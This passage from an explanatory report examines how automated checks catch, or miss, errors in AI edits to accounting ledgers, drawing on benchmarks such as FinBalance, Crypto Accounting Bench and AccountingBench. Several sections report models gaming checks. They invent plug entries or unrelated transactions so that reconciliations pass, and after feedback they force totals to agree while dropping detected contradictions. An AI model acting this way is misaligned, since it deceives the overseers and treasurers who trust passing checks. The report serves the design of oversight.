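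The charity's five March entries would produce similar accidents. A miner would find that every entry sums to zero, but also that every entry involves the bank and that every amount is a multiple of 10.00. A correct April payment of 45.00 for postage would break the last rule. Step 4 would probably not remove this rule, because that step tests how likely a pattern would be in random data, and five random amounts would almost never all be multiples of 10.00. A longer history would protect better against such accidents.

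More data doesn't help with a mistake that runs through the whole history. If the bookkeeper has always recorded delivery charges under printing instead of postage, the mined rule will require printing. The check will then pass a model that repeats the mistake and flag one that chooses the correct account.

Errors in the data can also hide a true rule. Daikon drops a candidate rule at the first counterexample, so one unbalanced entry among 10,000 would remove double-entry balance from its output. An overseer should therefore run the known rules on the old data first and have a person approve any mined rule before it becomes a hard check.

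### Rules proposed by a language model

Templates can't express many of the rules that matter in business documents, such as a requirement that the VAT number on an invoice match the one in the supplier table. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model. Its tool, Oca, works on Java programs.

GPT-4.1 mini reads the code and proposes up to five conditions at the start and end of each function. Simple filters remove conditions that are always true or use variables unavailable at that point, and the compiler rejects any that are not valid code. Oca inserts the remaining conditions into the program and runs the project's existing tests. It reports a condition as "held" if the tests evaluated it at least once and it was never false. This is weaker than proof because the tests may not cover a case that makes the condition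 false.

A proposed condition can run any code, so it might change the program's data or never finish. Oca switches off conditions that make a test fail or hang. A document checker can limit this risk by giving each rule a time limit and read-only access to the file.

The table compares the two tools.

| Measure | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled rules that were not true in general | 9 of 50 (18%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
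| Real bugs exposed | 9 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Time for 11 projects | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Disk space | 27 GB | 827 GB |

Two researchers judged the sampled rules without knowing which tool had produced them. They agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third settled the rest. In the bug test, each tool inferred its rules from a buggy program without access to the tests that reveal the bug. The bug counted as exposed if those tests then broke a rule that held in the repaired program.

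The bug results are the least certain part of the comparison, because five of the nine bugs Oca found came from a single project, and Daikon found more bugs than Oca in another. Daikon was also faster on four of the 11 projects. Oca's language model queries cost about $55 in total, so money is hardly an obstacle.

In an average project, 28% of the rules that Oca reported included a call to one of the project's own functions, which no Daikon template can do. A model can also use the meaning of names. For example, it could propose from the column headings "issue date" and "due date" that an invoice is never due before its issue date, and the rule could then be tested against past invoices. Arvan and colleagues studied only Java programs, so the error rate for documents may differ. At an error rate of 18%, a set of 100 proposed rules would include about 18 that a correct edit could break.

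### VerifiQuant and the coverage of a rule library

A library of rules helps only with the cases it covers. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, November 2026) measured this for a library of 250 financial formulas, which a language model wrote using three calls per formula. The system answers questions rather than editing documents, but it has to make a similar decision about when to block a number.

Each formula comes with what Ko and colleagues call a contract, which is different from an edit contract. The contract states when the formula applies, which inputs it needs, which values they may take and which ambiguities the user must resolve, and it includes the code for the calculation. The contract for loans, for example, rejects any interest rate of 1.0 or more, so a user who enters 6 instead of 0.06 gets a warning. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selects the contract, extracts the inputs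 from the question and checks whether any ambiguity remains. Fixed code does the other checks and the calculation.

The main test used 80 trap questions that should not be answered with a plain number. Twenty lacked an input, 20 had a value out of bounds, 20 left a convention open and 20 asked for something outside the system's scope. The table also shows results for 250 ordinary questions whose formulas were all in the library.

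| Method | Traps wrongly answered with a number | Ordinary questions answered | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a program, no checks | 48.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| General checks described in one prompt | 27.5% | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| The same checks in separate model calls | 15.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Separate calls, with each contract's rules as text | 8.8% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
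| VerifiQuant, with rules run as code | 10.4% | 84.0% | 81.2% |

The fall from 27.5% to 10.4% came from having specific rules and judging them in separate steps, not from running the checks. In the fourth row, a model that read the contract's rules as text, one stage at a time, did about as well on the traps without running any of them. Running the contract's own code did help the system answer more ordinary questions. The programs the model wrote for itself often failed to run.

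One trap changed a share's opening price from $150 to $2.50 and left the closing price at $165. The model with the general prompt reported a weekly gain of 6,500% in every run. The relevant contract flags changes above 200%, and VerifiQuant stopped every time. VerifiQuant's advantage came from traps like this one and from open conventions. The general prompt was enough for missing inputs and requests outside its scope.

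Fixed checks were also fast. In an earlier run, they added 0.2 seconds to the 6.6 seconds that the system needed to select a contract, extract the inputs and calculate. Asking the model about ambiguities raised the time to 12.7 seconds. Fixed code gives the same result for the same inputs, but the model's work varied enough that two identical runs disagreed on the diagnosis of 10 of the 80 traps.

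VerifiQuant was of little use on questions that needed formulas outside its library. Ko and colleagues rebuilt the library with 50 formulas and asked 199 questions that needed others. VerifiQuant gave no number for 88.9% of them and a correct number for 7.0%, while the model without checks answered 95.0% correctly. VerifiQuant's refusals barely reduced the share of wrong numbers, from 4.5% without checks to 4.0%.

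As the library of contracts grew from 25 to 188 formulas, the share of outside questions that received a wrong number rose from 2.2% to 4.8%, though not steadily. With more contracts to choose from, the model more often found one that looked suitable but wasn't.

Ko and colleagues also tested VerifiQuant on 80 new questions labelled by five people with finance training. It answered only 7 of the 34 that had a plain numerical answer. It turned down 24 because it found no suitable contract. The library had no suitable contract for 17 of these, and the search missed the contract for the other 7.

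A ledger avoids part of this problem because the double-entry balance rule applies to every entry, so nobody has to select it. Rules that depend on the type of transaction, such as the VAT rules for imports, need a selection step and can fail in the same way.

### Testing the checks with planted faults

Mutation testing plants many small faults and measures what share of them a set of checks rejects. Ko and colleagues used it on the part of VerifiQuant that approves patches to formulas. The system needs these patches when a different convention changes the calculation. The verifier runs the patched formula on five sample inputs and compares the patch's effect with the effect predicted in the contract.

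A program generated 906 faulty patches. The researchers excluded 27 that were arithmetically equivalent to a correct patch. The verifier rejected 859 of the remaining 879, or 97.7%.

| Fault in the patch | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Function call inserted | 179 of 179 |
| Patch too large | 179 of 179 |
| Operator swapped, such as plus for minus | 159 of 163 |
| Coefficient changed | 152 of 155 |
| Variable swapped | 29 of 32 |
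| Patch changes nothing | 161 of 171 |

The function calls and oversized patches break simple limits on a patch's form, so they are easy to catch. Without them, the detection rate is 96.2% (501 of 521).

Most of the 20 accepted patches were for formulas with a condition, of the form "if this is true, calculate it that way". None of the five sample inputs met the condition, so the faulty part never ran. If a share *p* of possible inputs meets a condition, the probability that *k* random samples all miss it is

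(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 10%, this probability is 59% with five samples and 0.5% with 50. Choosing at least one sample for each branch of the formula takes less work and is more reliable than adding random samples.

Document checks have the same weakness. If every sample invoice has the standard VAT rate, the samples don't test the rule for zero-rated goods. An overseer can make hundreds of copies of a real ledger, alter an amount, delete an entry or swap two accounts in each, and count how many copies fail the checks. The result applies only to the kinds of fault planted, as with the damaged outputs in DocOps.

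### How false alarms add up

Suppose each of *m* checks has a probability *a* of failing a correct edit, and the false alarms are independent of one another. A correct edit passes one check with probability 1 − *a*, and passes all of them with probability (1 − *a*)ᵐ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ.

With 100 independent checks that each raise a false alarm on 0.5% of correct edits, about 39% of correct edits would raise at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.394).

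| Number of checks | *a* = 0.5% | *a* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 22.1% |

To keep the overall rate at 1% with 100 checks, each check may fail only about one correct edit in 10,000.

Real checks are not independent. A payment that reaches the bank a few days late may trigger several at once, and this overlap lowers the overall false-alarm rate. If each of 100 checks fails on 0.5% of correct edits, the overall rate must lie between 0.5%, if they all fail on the same edits, and 50%, if no two fail on the same edit.

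Exact rules add nothing to the total. A correct ledger always balances, so a correctly programmed balance check never flags one (*a* = 0). An organisation can use as many exact rules as it likes. It only needs to restrict the number of checks with estimated limits, such as a maximum for travel costs, and of mined rules that may hold only by coincidence.

False alarms also make real errors harder to notice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits are wrong and the checks catch 16 of them. At a false alarm rate of 39.4%, 386 of the 980 correct edits also fail, so only 4% of the failed edits are wrong. If each check raised false alarms a tenth as often, there would be 48 false alarms and that share would rise to 25%.

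### Locating the wrong field

A failed check shows that some fields disagree, but not which one is wrong. Fellegi and Holt proposed changing as few fields as possible to make a record pass every rule. They reasoned that errors are fairly rare, so one wrong field is more likely than two. Most automatic correction in official statistics still follows this principle, according to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* (2016).

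In one of their examples, a survey record describes a married person under 15 who is the spouse of the head of a household. There are two rules:

- Nobody under 15 has ever been married.
- Nobody who is not currently married is the spouse of the head.

The record breaks only the rule about age and marriage. Changing "married" to "single" satisfies that rule but breaks the other, and no other marital status works either. This is because the two rules together imply a third, that nobody under 15 is the spouse of the head, and the record breaks that rule too. Age is the only field in both broken rules, so changing the age alone is enough. Fellegi and Holt proved that once a program has all the implied rules, it can always repair a record by changing any set of fields that includes at least one from each broken rule.

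The principle works well on the leaflet invoice if a model changes the total with VAT from 120.00 to 102.00. Changing the VAT to 2.00 would make the totals agree, but it would break the rule for the 20% rate. Lowering the total without VAT would contradict the invoice lines. Only the total with VAT can be corrected without changing anything else.

With fewer rules, several fields may tie as the possible error. If an invoice has lines of 40.00, 52.00 and 10.00 and a total of 75.00, changing any one of the four numbers could make the sum right. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* describes a common refinement that gives each field a confidence weight and minimises the total weight of the changed fields. For an AI editor, the fields in the latest edit could have the lowest weights.

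The smallest repair can also undo a correct change. In the earlier train ticket example, the model raised the debit to 90.00 as asked but did not update the credit and the two totals. Completing the edit takes three changes, while putting the debit back to 80.00 takes one. Both repairs make the ledger valid, but only the first records the true price. Fellegi and Holt's assumption suits stray errors on survey forms better than edits a model has left incomplete.

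Large rule sets make the search take a lot of computation, even though testing the rules takes little. *Extending the Fellegi-Holt Model of Statistical Data Editing* (2002), from the US Census Bureau, mentions cases with more than 10³⁰ distinct patterns of rules, far too many for a program to generate every implied rule in advance. When a program can generate all the implied rules, it can also find contradictions, because if the rules together forbid a value that the schema allows, one of the implied rules will involve only that field.

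### Over-editing in official statistics

For decades, many statistical agencies assumed that more checks meant better data. Statisticians call the correction of survey data "editing", and Statistics Canada's *Quality Guidelines* define "over-editing" as further editing that has a negligible effect on the final estimates.

Leopold Granquist of Statistics Sweden summarised the evidence in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Data Editing Workshop and Exposition* (1996), drawing partly on a review with his colleague Kovar:

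- Editing took 20 to 40% of survey budgets.
- Only 20 to 30% of follow-up contacts with respondents led to a changed value.
- The largest 10 to 15% of changes to economic data made up about 90% of the total change.
- Newer methods could cut manual checking by half or more without affecting the estimates.

Computer editing delayed the results of the World Fertility Survey by about a year. Some reviewers altered data just to make it pass the checks, which Granquist called "creative editing". In *The New View on Editing*, Granquist (1997) concluded that the improvement in quality did not justify the heavy cost, and that agencies should use editing mainly to find the causes of errors.

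These figures come from surveys, where the aim is an accurate total and a small error in one form hardly matters. In a ledger, a wrong payment of 45.00 matters to the supplier who receives it. Granquist also did not criticize every check. He distinguished fatal edits, which find values that are certainly wrong, from query edits, which find suspicious values and caused most of the cost. This is much like the distinction between hard and soft checks.

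His remedies also suit soft checks on AI edits. An overseer can record how often each check fails and how often those failures lead to corrections, then loosen or remove the checks that seldom find errors. XBRL US did something similar when it took "other income" off its list of values that should not be negative. The overseer can also rank the remaining flags by the size of the possible error, so that a doubtful 9,000.00 is reviewed before a doubtful 9.00.

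## Errors that pass every check

A ledger can satisfy hundreds of rules and still show a payment under the wrong heading. To find a substantive error like this, an overseer needs a more specific rule, a record from outside the ledger, or a person who knows what the payment was for. The table lists five kinds of substantive error, with examples from the charity's books. It also includes an unrequested edit that makes the ledger more accurate.

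| Problem | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | The model records a 45.00 banner from the printer under travel | A rule, if the printer never sells travel; otherwise judgement |
| Wrong period | The charity pays 60.00 in March to hire a hall in April, and the model records a March expense | A rule, if the file contains the date of the hire; otherwise the hall's invoice |
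| Wrong counterparty | The model records a payment to the caterer as a payment to the printer | Outside data, such as the payee's name on the bank statement |
| Wrong supporting document | The model attaches the leaflet invoice to the poster payment | A rule, if the amounts differ; judgement, if the document looks right but doesn't prove the claim |
| Invented entry | The model adds 25.00 of postage, paid in cash, that nobody spent | Outside data, such as receipts or a count of the cash box |
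| Correct edit nobody asked for | While correcting the train tickets, the model moves an old delivery charge from printing to postage, where it belongs | An edit contract; a person then decides whether to keep the change |

An entry in the wrong category can pass a careful reconciliation. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks in ten invented companies, and published an eleventh company as a sample. In one of the sample tasks, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an expense, but the fees were costs advanced for a client and should have been recorded as an asset. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared the list of client advances with the matching ledger account, and they agreed because both were zero. Three other comparisons also passed, and the model concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had not opened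 the addendum on cost recovery that settled how to treat the fees. Someone who had read the addendum could write a rule to send all such fees to the right account, but writing it takes the same judgement that the model failed to apply.

Using figures from the wrong period is a common error when agents look up financial data. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark of such lookups, 213 of the agents' 501 errors (43%) were of this kind, while 35 were sign errors. One cause was that a company's first financial quarter may not begin in January. A rule can compare dates if the file contains them, but it has to read them correctly. In *Priced, not passed* (2026), a test of accounting agents, fixed rules missed all 15 cut-off errors whose dates were in a different format. A bank statement is little help in checking when the charity used the hall, since it shows only when the charity paid.

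Bank statements are more useful for catching a wrong counterparty. But if the charity pays through a card processor, the statement may show only the processor's name, and the treasurer then needs the supplier's statement of account.

A wrong supporting document is harder to detect when it concerns the right transaction. In another APEX-Accounting task, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted. The release required the donor's written authorisation, but the model accepted a report by the programme director instead. A rule could require every release to have a document labelled "donor authorisation", but if the model also chose the label, it could give that label to the report and the check would pass. To catch the error, somebody has to read the document or ask the donor.

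Models can also invent a single value inside a genuine record. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting transcript that gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years. A model recorded "25 to 35", which fitted the schema. Across 21 models extracting data from text, most outputs fitted the schema, but 17 to 31% of the values did not match the reference. The true error rate is lower, because the scoring required an exact match and counted "USA" as wrong where the reference had "United States".

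An unrequested correction passes any accuracy check, including a comparison with receipts, but it can still cause trouble. If the charity's trustees have already approved the March accounts, moving the delivery charge means the ledger no longer matches the approved version.

### Crypto Accounting Bench

The most detailed evidence on wrong categories comes from *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, September 2026). The benchmark tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 118 crypto-asset transactions from the books of seven organisations. For each transaction, the models had to write the entry that the organisation had posted. Each model attempted every task three times, which gave 4,248 attempts.

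The models received the date, value and direction of the transaction, the wallet and its legal owner, evidence about the other party, the history of similar transactions, and the organisation's full list of accounts. The median list had 569 accounts. The main decision was usually which account to use (the "deciding account" in the study), for example which income account a receipt belonged to.

A fixed program compared the models' entries with the recorded ones:

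| Part of the entry | Agreement with the recorded entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity of the asset | 100.0% |
| Debit or credit side | 98.1% |
| Amount | 97.8% |
| Deciding account | 56.3% |

These figures are averages over the 12 models, using the best of each model's three attempts at a task, so they overstate how well a single attempt does. The high agreement on amounts is also less impressive because the prompt supplied the transaction values, and the models mostly had to copy or combine them.

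Counts over all the attempts show the same contrast. An attempt can have several faults, so the rows overlap.

| Fault | Attempts | Share of 4,248 |
|---|---|---|
| A line posted to the wrong account | 2,328 | 54.8% |
| Wrong deciding account | 1,997 | 47.0% |
| Wrong general treatment of the transaction | 1,073 | 25.3% |
| Wrong amount | 198 | 4.7% |

In 2,141 of the 2,328 attempts with a misposted line, the entry had the right number of lines. The models had replaced one account with another, often choosing a generic account where the organisation used a specific one. Given three attempts, a model produced a fully acceptable entry at least once on only about half the tasks. Kimi K3 did best on this measure, at 56.8%.

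Every attempt also went through seven gates, one of which tests whether debits equal credits. Khattab and colleagues say that the models generally produced balanced entries, but the appendix gives no separate count of entries that failed the balance gate. The closest figure covers the 1,917 attempts that received full marks for their accounting. Of these, 92 (4.8%) failed at least one gate, for reasons that included merging two postings into one and writing an account name that wasn't in the recorded entry. At most 92 attempts in that group therefore failed the balance gate, but the figure doesn't cover attempts with lower marks.

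The researchers also tested the gates by replacing every amount in the recorded entries with 999.99. The altered entries still balanced, and they failed only the gate for material errors, which relies on an AI judge that can see the original entry. They still scored 0.85 or 0.90 out of 1. An overseer of new entries has no recorded answer to compare them with, but a rule that compares each amount with the value of the underlying transaction would catch this fault.

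More rules might also catch some of the wrong accounts. In 22 tasks, the two wallets belonged to different companies in the same group, so the entry had to record a debt between them. Models chose the wrong treatment for transactions between companies in 454 attempts. If the records name each wallet's owner, a program can compare the names and require an account for debts within the group. It still can't determine which of those accounts is right unless the organisation has written down how it chooses between them.

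Other choices depended on knowledge that is harder to put into a rule. Two identical receipts of a digital currency could belong to different accounts because they came from different trading strategies. Average scores were highest for fees (87.5%), where there is little to decide, and lowest for income and expenses (67.5%).

The answer key contains what each organisation recorded, and nobody audited those entries for the study. Another account may sometimes have been just as defensible, and if a bookkeeper made a mistake, a model had to repeat it to get full marks. The 56.3% therefore measures agreement with each organisation's own practice, and disagreement isn't always an error. Consistency with that practice still matters to an overseer, because a charity that records rent under a different heading each month can't compare its costs over time. The study comes from a vendor, Entendre Finance,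 which has a commercial interest in how well general-purpose models do this work.

APEX-Accounting found a similar pattern with a different answer key, written by accountants. Benchek and colleagues used an AI judge to classify 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. The judge classed none as calculation failures and 22 as faulty reasoning about non-numerical information. In another 16, the model chose the wrong way to filter, join or add up data, which can produce a wrong figure from correct arithmetic.

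Choosing an account is sometimes the easier part of writing an entry. In a vendor's test described in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, a model could score 92% at picking the account for a bank charge but only 30 to 40% at writing a complete entry with exact debits and credits. Bank charges probably leave fewer plausible accounts to choose from than the transactions in Crypto Accounting Bench. For a small charity with four accounts, the error rate could be much lower than on the benchmark.

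### Beancount entries that compile and are wrong

In the Beancount study by Figueroa and colleagues, the balance check caught 69% of the wrong entries. The study also shows how much errors that pass every check vary between models. Each model had to describe a business event that would change a company's ability to pay its short-term debts, then write the entry for it. The two coding models produced no entry in any of their 120 samples. The table shows the results for the other three, with 60 samples each.

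| Outcome | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown account | 27 | 21 | 5 | 53 |
| Does not balance | 10 | 23 | 37 | 70 |
| Compiles but is wrong | 17 | 7 | 8 | 32 |
| Correct | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 |

Beancount accepted 57 entries, and 32 of them (56%) were wrong. One described a company that received 700 euros from the "sale" of its own long-term debts. The entry balances because it adds 700 euros to both cash and debt, but that records borrowing, and a company can't raise cash by selling what it owes. A rule that forbids the word "sale" next to a debt account would catch this entry but miss the same mistake in other words. When the researchers showed GPT-4o ten of the nonsensical descriptions, it recognised none of the problems.

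Mistral produced the fewest unbalanced entries, but its accepted entries were wrong most often, so a low rate of failed checks did not indicate that accepted entries were right. It produced 10 unbalanced entries, compared with 37 for Qwen 2, but 17 of its 23 accepted entries were wrong (74%), compared with 8 of 18 for Qwen 2 (44%). The samples are small, and some unbalanced entries may be counted in the unknown-account row because the researchers gave that error priority.

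### How many passing edits are still wrong

Suppose 10% of edits are wrong, and the checks catch 60% of the wrong edits without failing any correct ones. Out of 1,000 edits, 100 are wrong. The checks stop 60 of them, and the other 40 pass, as do the 900 correct edits. So 40 of the 940 passing edits, or 4.3%, are wrong.

In general, if a share *q* of edits is wrong and the detection rate is *d*, the share of passing edits that are wrong is

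*r* = *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

If 4.3% of passing edits are wrong and errors are independent, a month with 20 passing edits has a 58% chance of containing at least one wrong edit (1 − 0.957²⁰).

False alarms raise the error rate among passing edits because they remove correct edits from that group. At the 39.4% false alarm rate from the earlier example of 100 checks, only about 545 of the 900 correct edits would pass. The 40 undetected errors would then make up 6.8% of passing edits, until somebody reviewed the false alarms and released those edits. The calculation also assumes that a rejected edit stays out of the ledger. If the model gets a second attempt, the result depends on whether it fixes the error or only makes the check pass.

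The detection rate changes with the model. Suppose the 60 errors the checks caught were all arithmetic slips, and the 40 they missed were all errors of judgement, such as choosing the wrong account. The next table keeps the same checks and varies the model.

| Model | Arithmetic errors per 1,000 edits | Judgement errors per 1,000 edits | All edits that are wrong | Detection rate | Passing edits that are wrong |
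|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 10.0% | 60% | 4.3% |
| Better at arithmetic | 15 | 40 | 5.5% | 27% | 4.1% |
| Much better at arithmetic | 3 | 40 | 4.3% | 7% | 4.0% |
| Better at both | 3 | 20 | 2.3% | 13% | 2.0% |

The model that is much better at arithmetic makes fewer than half as many errors as the original, but its passing edits are hardly more reliable. With the original model, a pass lowers the chance that an edit is wrong from 10.0% to 4.3%. With the model that is better at arithmetic, a pass lowers the chance only from 4.3% to 4.0%, so the treasurer learns almost nothing from it. Halving the errors of judgement halves the chance that a passing edit is wrong.

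The checks still catch every arithmetic error, and they protect against the old errors returning because of an unusually long document or a faulty update. But a detection rate measured on one model's errors doesn't carry over to its successor.

Crypto Accounting Bench resembles the third row of the table. At least 2,328 attempts differed from the recorded entry. A check that caught every wrong amount and nothing else would stop 198 of these faulty attempts, or at most 8.5%.

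*The Constraint Tax* measured a related effect in three very small models that answered simple puzzles. Without enforcement, 61.5% of their outputs fitted the schema, and about one in five of those was correct. When the decoder enforced the schema, every output fitted, but only 11% were correct. In a separate calendar test, one model's output was valid but booked 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Larger models lose less accuracy, or none, when they have to follow a schema.

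An overseer can estimate the remaining risk by having a bookkeeper compare a random sample of passing edits with the receipts. If 8 of 200 are wrong, the error rate among passing edits is probably between 2% and 8%. The sample has to come from edits that passed, because the failed ones mostly contain errors the checks already find.

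## What models do when shown a failed check

When an edit fails a check, the monitoring loop can roll it back, which uses the check only as a monitor. The loop can instead return the edit to the model with a description of the failure, which makes the check feedback as well. The model can use that description to produce a version that passes, but this version may be correct or may contain a new error that the check doesn't detect.

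In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 edits were wrong and the checks stopped 60 of them, so 4.3% of the edits that passed were wrong. Suppose the model now gets a second attempt at those 60. It corrects 45 and changes the other 15 in a way that passes the checks but leaves the ledger wrong. All 1,000 edits now pass, and 55 of them (5.5%) are wrong. The treasurer gains 45 correct edits, but a pass is now weaker evidence that an edit is right.

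Feedback has this effect whenever second attempts that pass are wrong more often than first attempts that pass. Here, 25% of passing second attempts (15 of 60) are wrong, compared with 4.3% of passing first attempts. An overseer should therefore record which attempt passed and sample the second attempts separately.

### Plug entries and AccountingBench

Suppose a model enters the charity's posters as 50.00 instead of 60.00 on both lines. The ledger then shows 500.00 in the bank, while the statement shows 490.00. The checker returns the edit with a note that the bank balance is 10.00 too high. The table shows four possible responses.

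| Second attempt | Bank (should be 490.00) | Entries (should be 5) | State of the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the posters to 60.00 | 490.00 | 5 | Correct |
| Add a bus fare of 10.00 that nobody paid | 490.00 | 6, fails | Two errors |
| Raise the train tickets to 90.00 | 490.00 | 5 | Two errors |
| Report that the balances don't agree | 500.00, fails | 5 | One error, which a person can look for |

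The bus fare is a plug entry, one with no real basis that makes the figures agree. Raising the train ticket figure also makes them agree without adding an entry, so it passes the entry-count check too.

An early case with real books is AccountingBench, which Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published in July 2025. It tested whether models could close the books of a real business, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. The models consistently passed the benchmark's reconciliation checks, even when they had become confused about the accounts. Penrose's explanation, quoted on the news site frontpage, is that a model could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones, which the prompt had explicitly forbidden. The benchmark used only one company's books, so it doesn't show how often AI editors make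 plug entries in general.

A model may also invent a figure even when no check has failed, if it can see the total it has to reach. *LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, describes a pipeline that made up a deduction to make the arithmetic match the document's stated total.

The closest thing to a repeat of AccountingBench is an informal test in Moriarity (2026), *Claude is my accountant now*, which gave Claude Opus 4.5 a year of bank and payment records from a small software business with about $20,000 of revenue. The model asked for the opening balances and the purpose of an unclear $300 expense, and finished in about six minutes. Its closing cash figure of $2,728.70 matched the two real account balances. This is encouraging, particularly because the model asked about the $300 instead of guessing. But the books were simple, and a plug entry would also have produced a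 matching cash balance.

APEX-Accounting, the benchmark of month-end tasks from the previous section, covers similar work with different companies and grading. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports a top score of 71.5% and concludes that the best agents can't yet close the books reliably. The benchmark grades finished answers against criteria written by accountants, so it doesn't measure how often a model forces a reconciliation.

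### Reported and replayed balance sheets in FinBalance

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) reports a controlled test of feedback in accounting. The researchers built 710 sets of documents for invented businesses. Each set includes invoices, bank statements, contracts and similar papers, along with the opening balances and a list of accounts. The model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, report the closing balance sheet and say whether the documents contradict one another.

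The documents are consistent in 480 of the records. The other 230 contain a planted contradiction, with ten examples of each of 23 kinds. In one, a seller charges no sales tax, relying on an expired exemption certificate. The right response to such a record is to name the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

The researchers scored each balance sheet in two ways. The reported score is the share of records in which the model's own balance sheet was exactly right. For the replayed score, a program instead calculated the balance sheet by applying the model's entries to the opening balances. The table gives both scores for the 480 consistent records.

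| Model | Reported | Replayed | Gap in points | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 | 94% |

Four of the six models had a gap of 26 to 41 points. They often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet and then added them up wrongly. GPT-5 had no gap, and Grok-4.3 had a small one but left out most of the entries. Stronger models released since then may add up more reliably.

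The replayed score does not account for which documents the model cites. In a smaller set of records, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Its entries matched the expected ones 57% of the time when citations weren't counted, but only 5% of its answers were entirely correct. No balance check can detect a wrong citation, because the cited document doesn't affect the totals.

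### One round of ledger feedback

Tumpati and colleagues then gave three of the models with a gap a second attempt. A program compared the reported balance sheet with the replayed one and returned the difference for each section. For example, a message might list current assets as 48,500 in the report and 51,300 according to the entries, a difference of −2,800. The messages showed only where two parts of the model's own work disagreed, and did not include the correct answers.

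This test used 143 records, 120 consistent and 23 contradictory. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for all three models. The share of contradictions correctly identified fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash (3 records), 17 for Qwen 3 235B (4 records) and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (12 records). The drop for Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant. After a second round of feedback, its total gain in correct balance sheets grew from 32.5 to 35.8 points, but its total drop in contradictions identified grew from 13 to 21.7 points, and that larger drop was statistically significant.

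The researchers suggest that the content of the feedback message causes this. The message lists differences between totals and includes no instruction to reread the documents, so a model that has overlooked a contradiction makes the totals agree. It then produces a consistent balance sheet from a contradictory record, even though it shouldn't produce one at all.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A contradiction the model overlooked on its first attempt already counted as a miss, so feedback about it can't lower the detection rate. For the rate to fall, models must also have dropped or changed some correct answers they would have given without feedback. Tumpati and colleagues describe the behaviour but don't claim to have established its internal cause.

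A program could have supplied much of the benefit without a second attempt by the model. If software calculates the balance sheet from the model's entries, the balance sheet earns the replayed score, which for Gemini 3 Flash is 31 points higher than the reported score. This also leaves the model no difference to reconcile. In 45 records, Gemini 3 Flash's entries gave the right balance sheet but the one it reported was wrong. Choosing the best of three answers fixed 28.9% of these records and one round of feedback fixed 84.4%, while having a program add up the entries would have fixed all of them.

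*Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) found a similar trade-off in another field, software verification. It asked a model for verdicts on 32 tasks and then gave it the raw results of an automatic checker. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Verdict | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| Incorrect | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Unresolved | 18.3 | 3.0 |

Feedback turned about 15 unresolved cases into verdicts, and roughly four in ten of those verdicts were wrong. That may be a good trade if somebody reviews every verdict, but it is a bad one if people review only the cases marked "unresolved".

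### A recalculation loop for spreadsheets

Feedback caused no visible harm in a test of spreadsheet editing. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes a loop in a commercial AI analyst called Leni. It recalculates formulas that an edit has left out of date, and works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and saves it.
2. LibreOffice, a free office program, recalculates every formula.
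3. Separate code reads the resulting values.
4. A small model trained for this job compares the values with the request.
5. If it finds a discrepancy, Claude makes a correction and the small model checks again.

A fixed program does only the recalculation, and a model makes the comparison. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.25%. Better prompts and supporting software raised this to 89.75%, and the loop added another 1.5 points, or six tasks, bringing it to 91.25%.

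The loop ran on 397 tasks, in which 40 workbooks had errors. It flagged eight of them, and Claude repaired six. It missed the other 32 and raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. Dastidar relates these figures with a formula. If a share *p* of edits is right before the loop, the share afterwards is

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*,

where *c* is the share of errors that the loop catches and *r* the share of caught errors that the model repairs. The false alarm rate is *f*, and *b* is the chance that a false alarm leads the model to damage a correct edit. With 10% of workbooks wrong, *c* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.75, the gain is 1.5 points. If the loop also raised false alarms on 1% of correct workbooks and the model damaged half of those, it would lose about 0.45 points of that gain.

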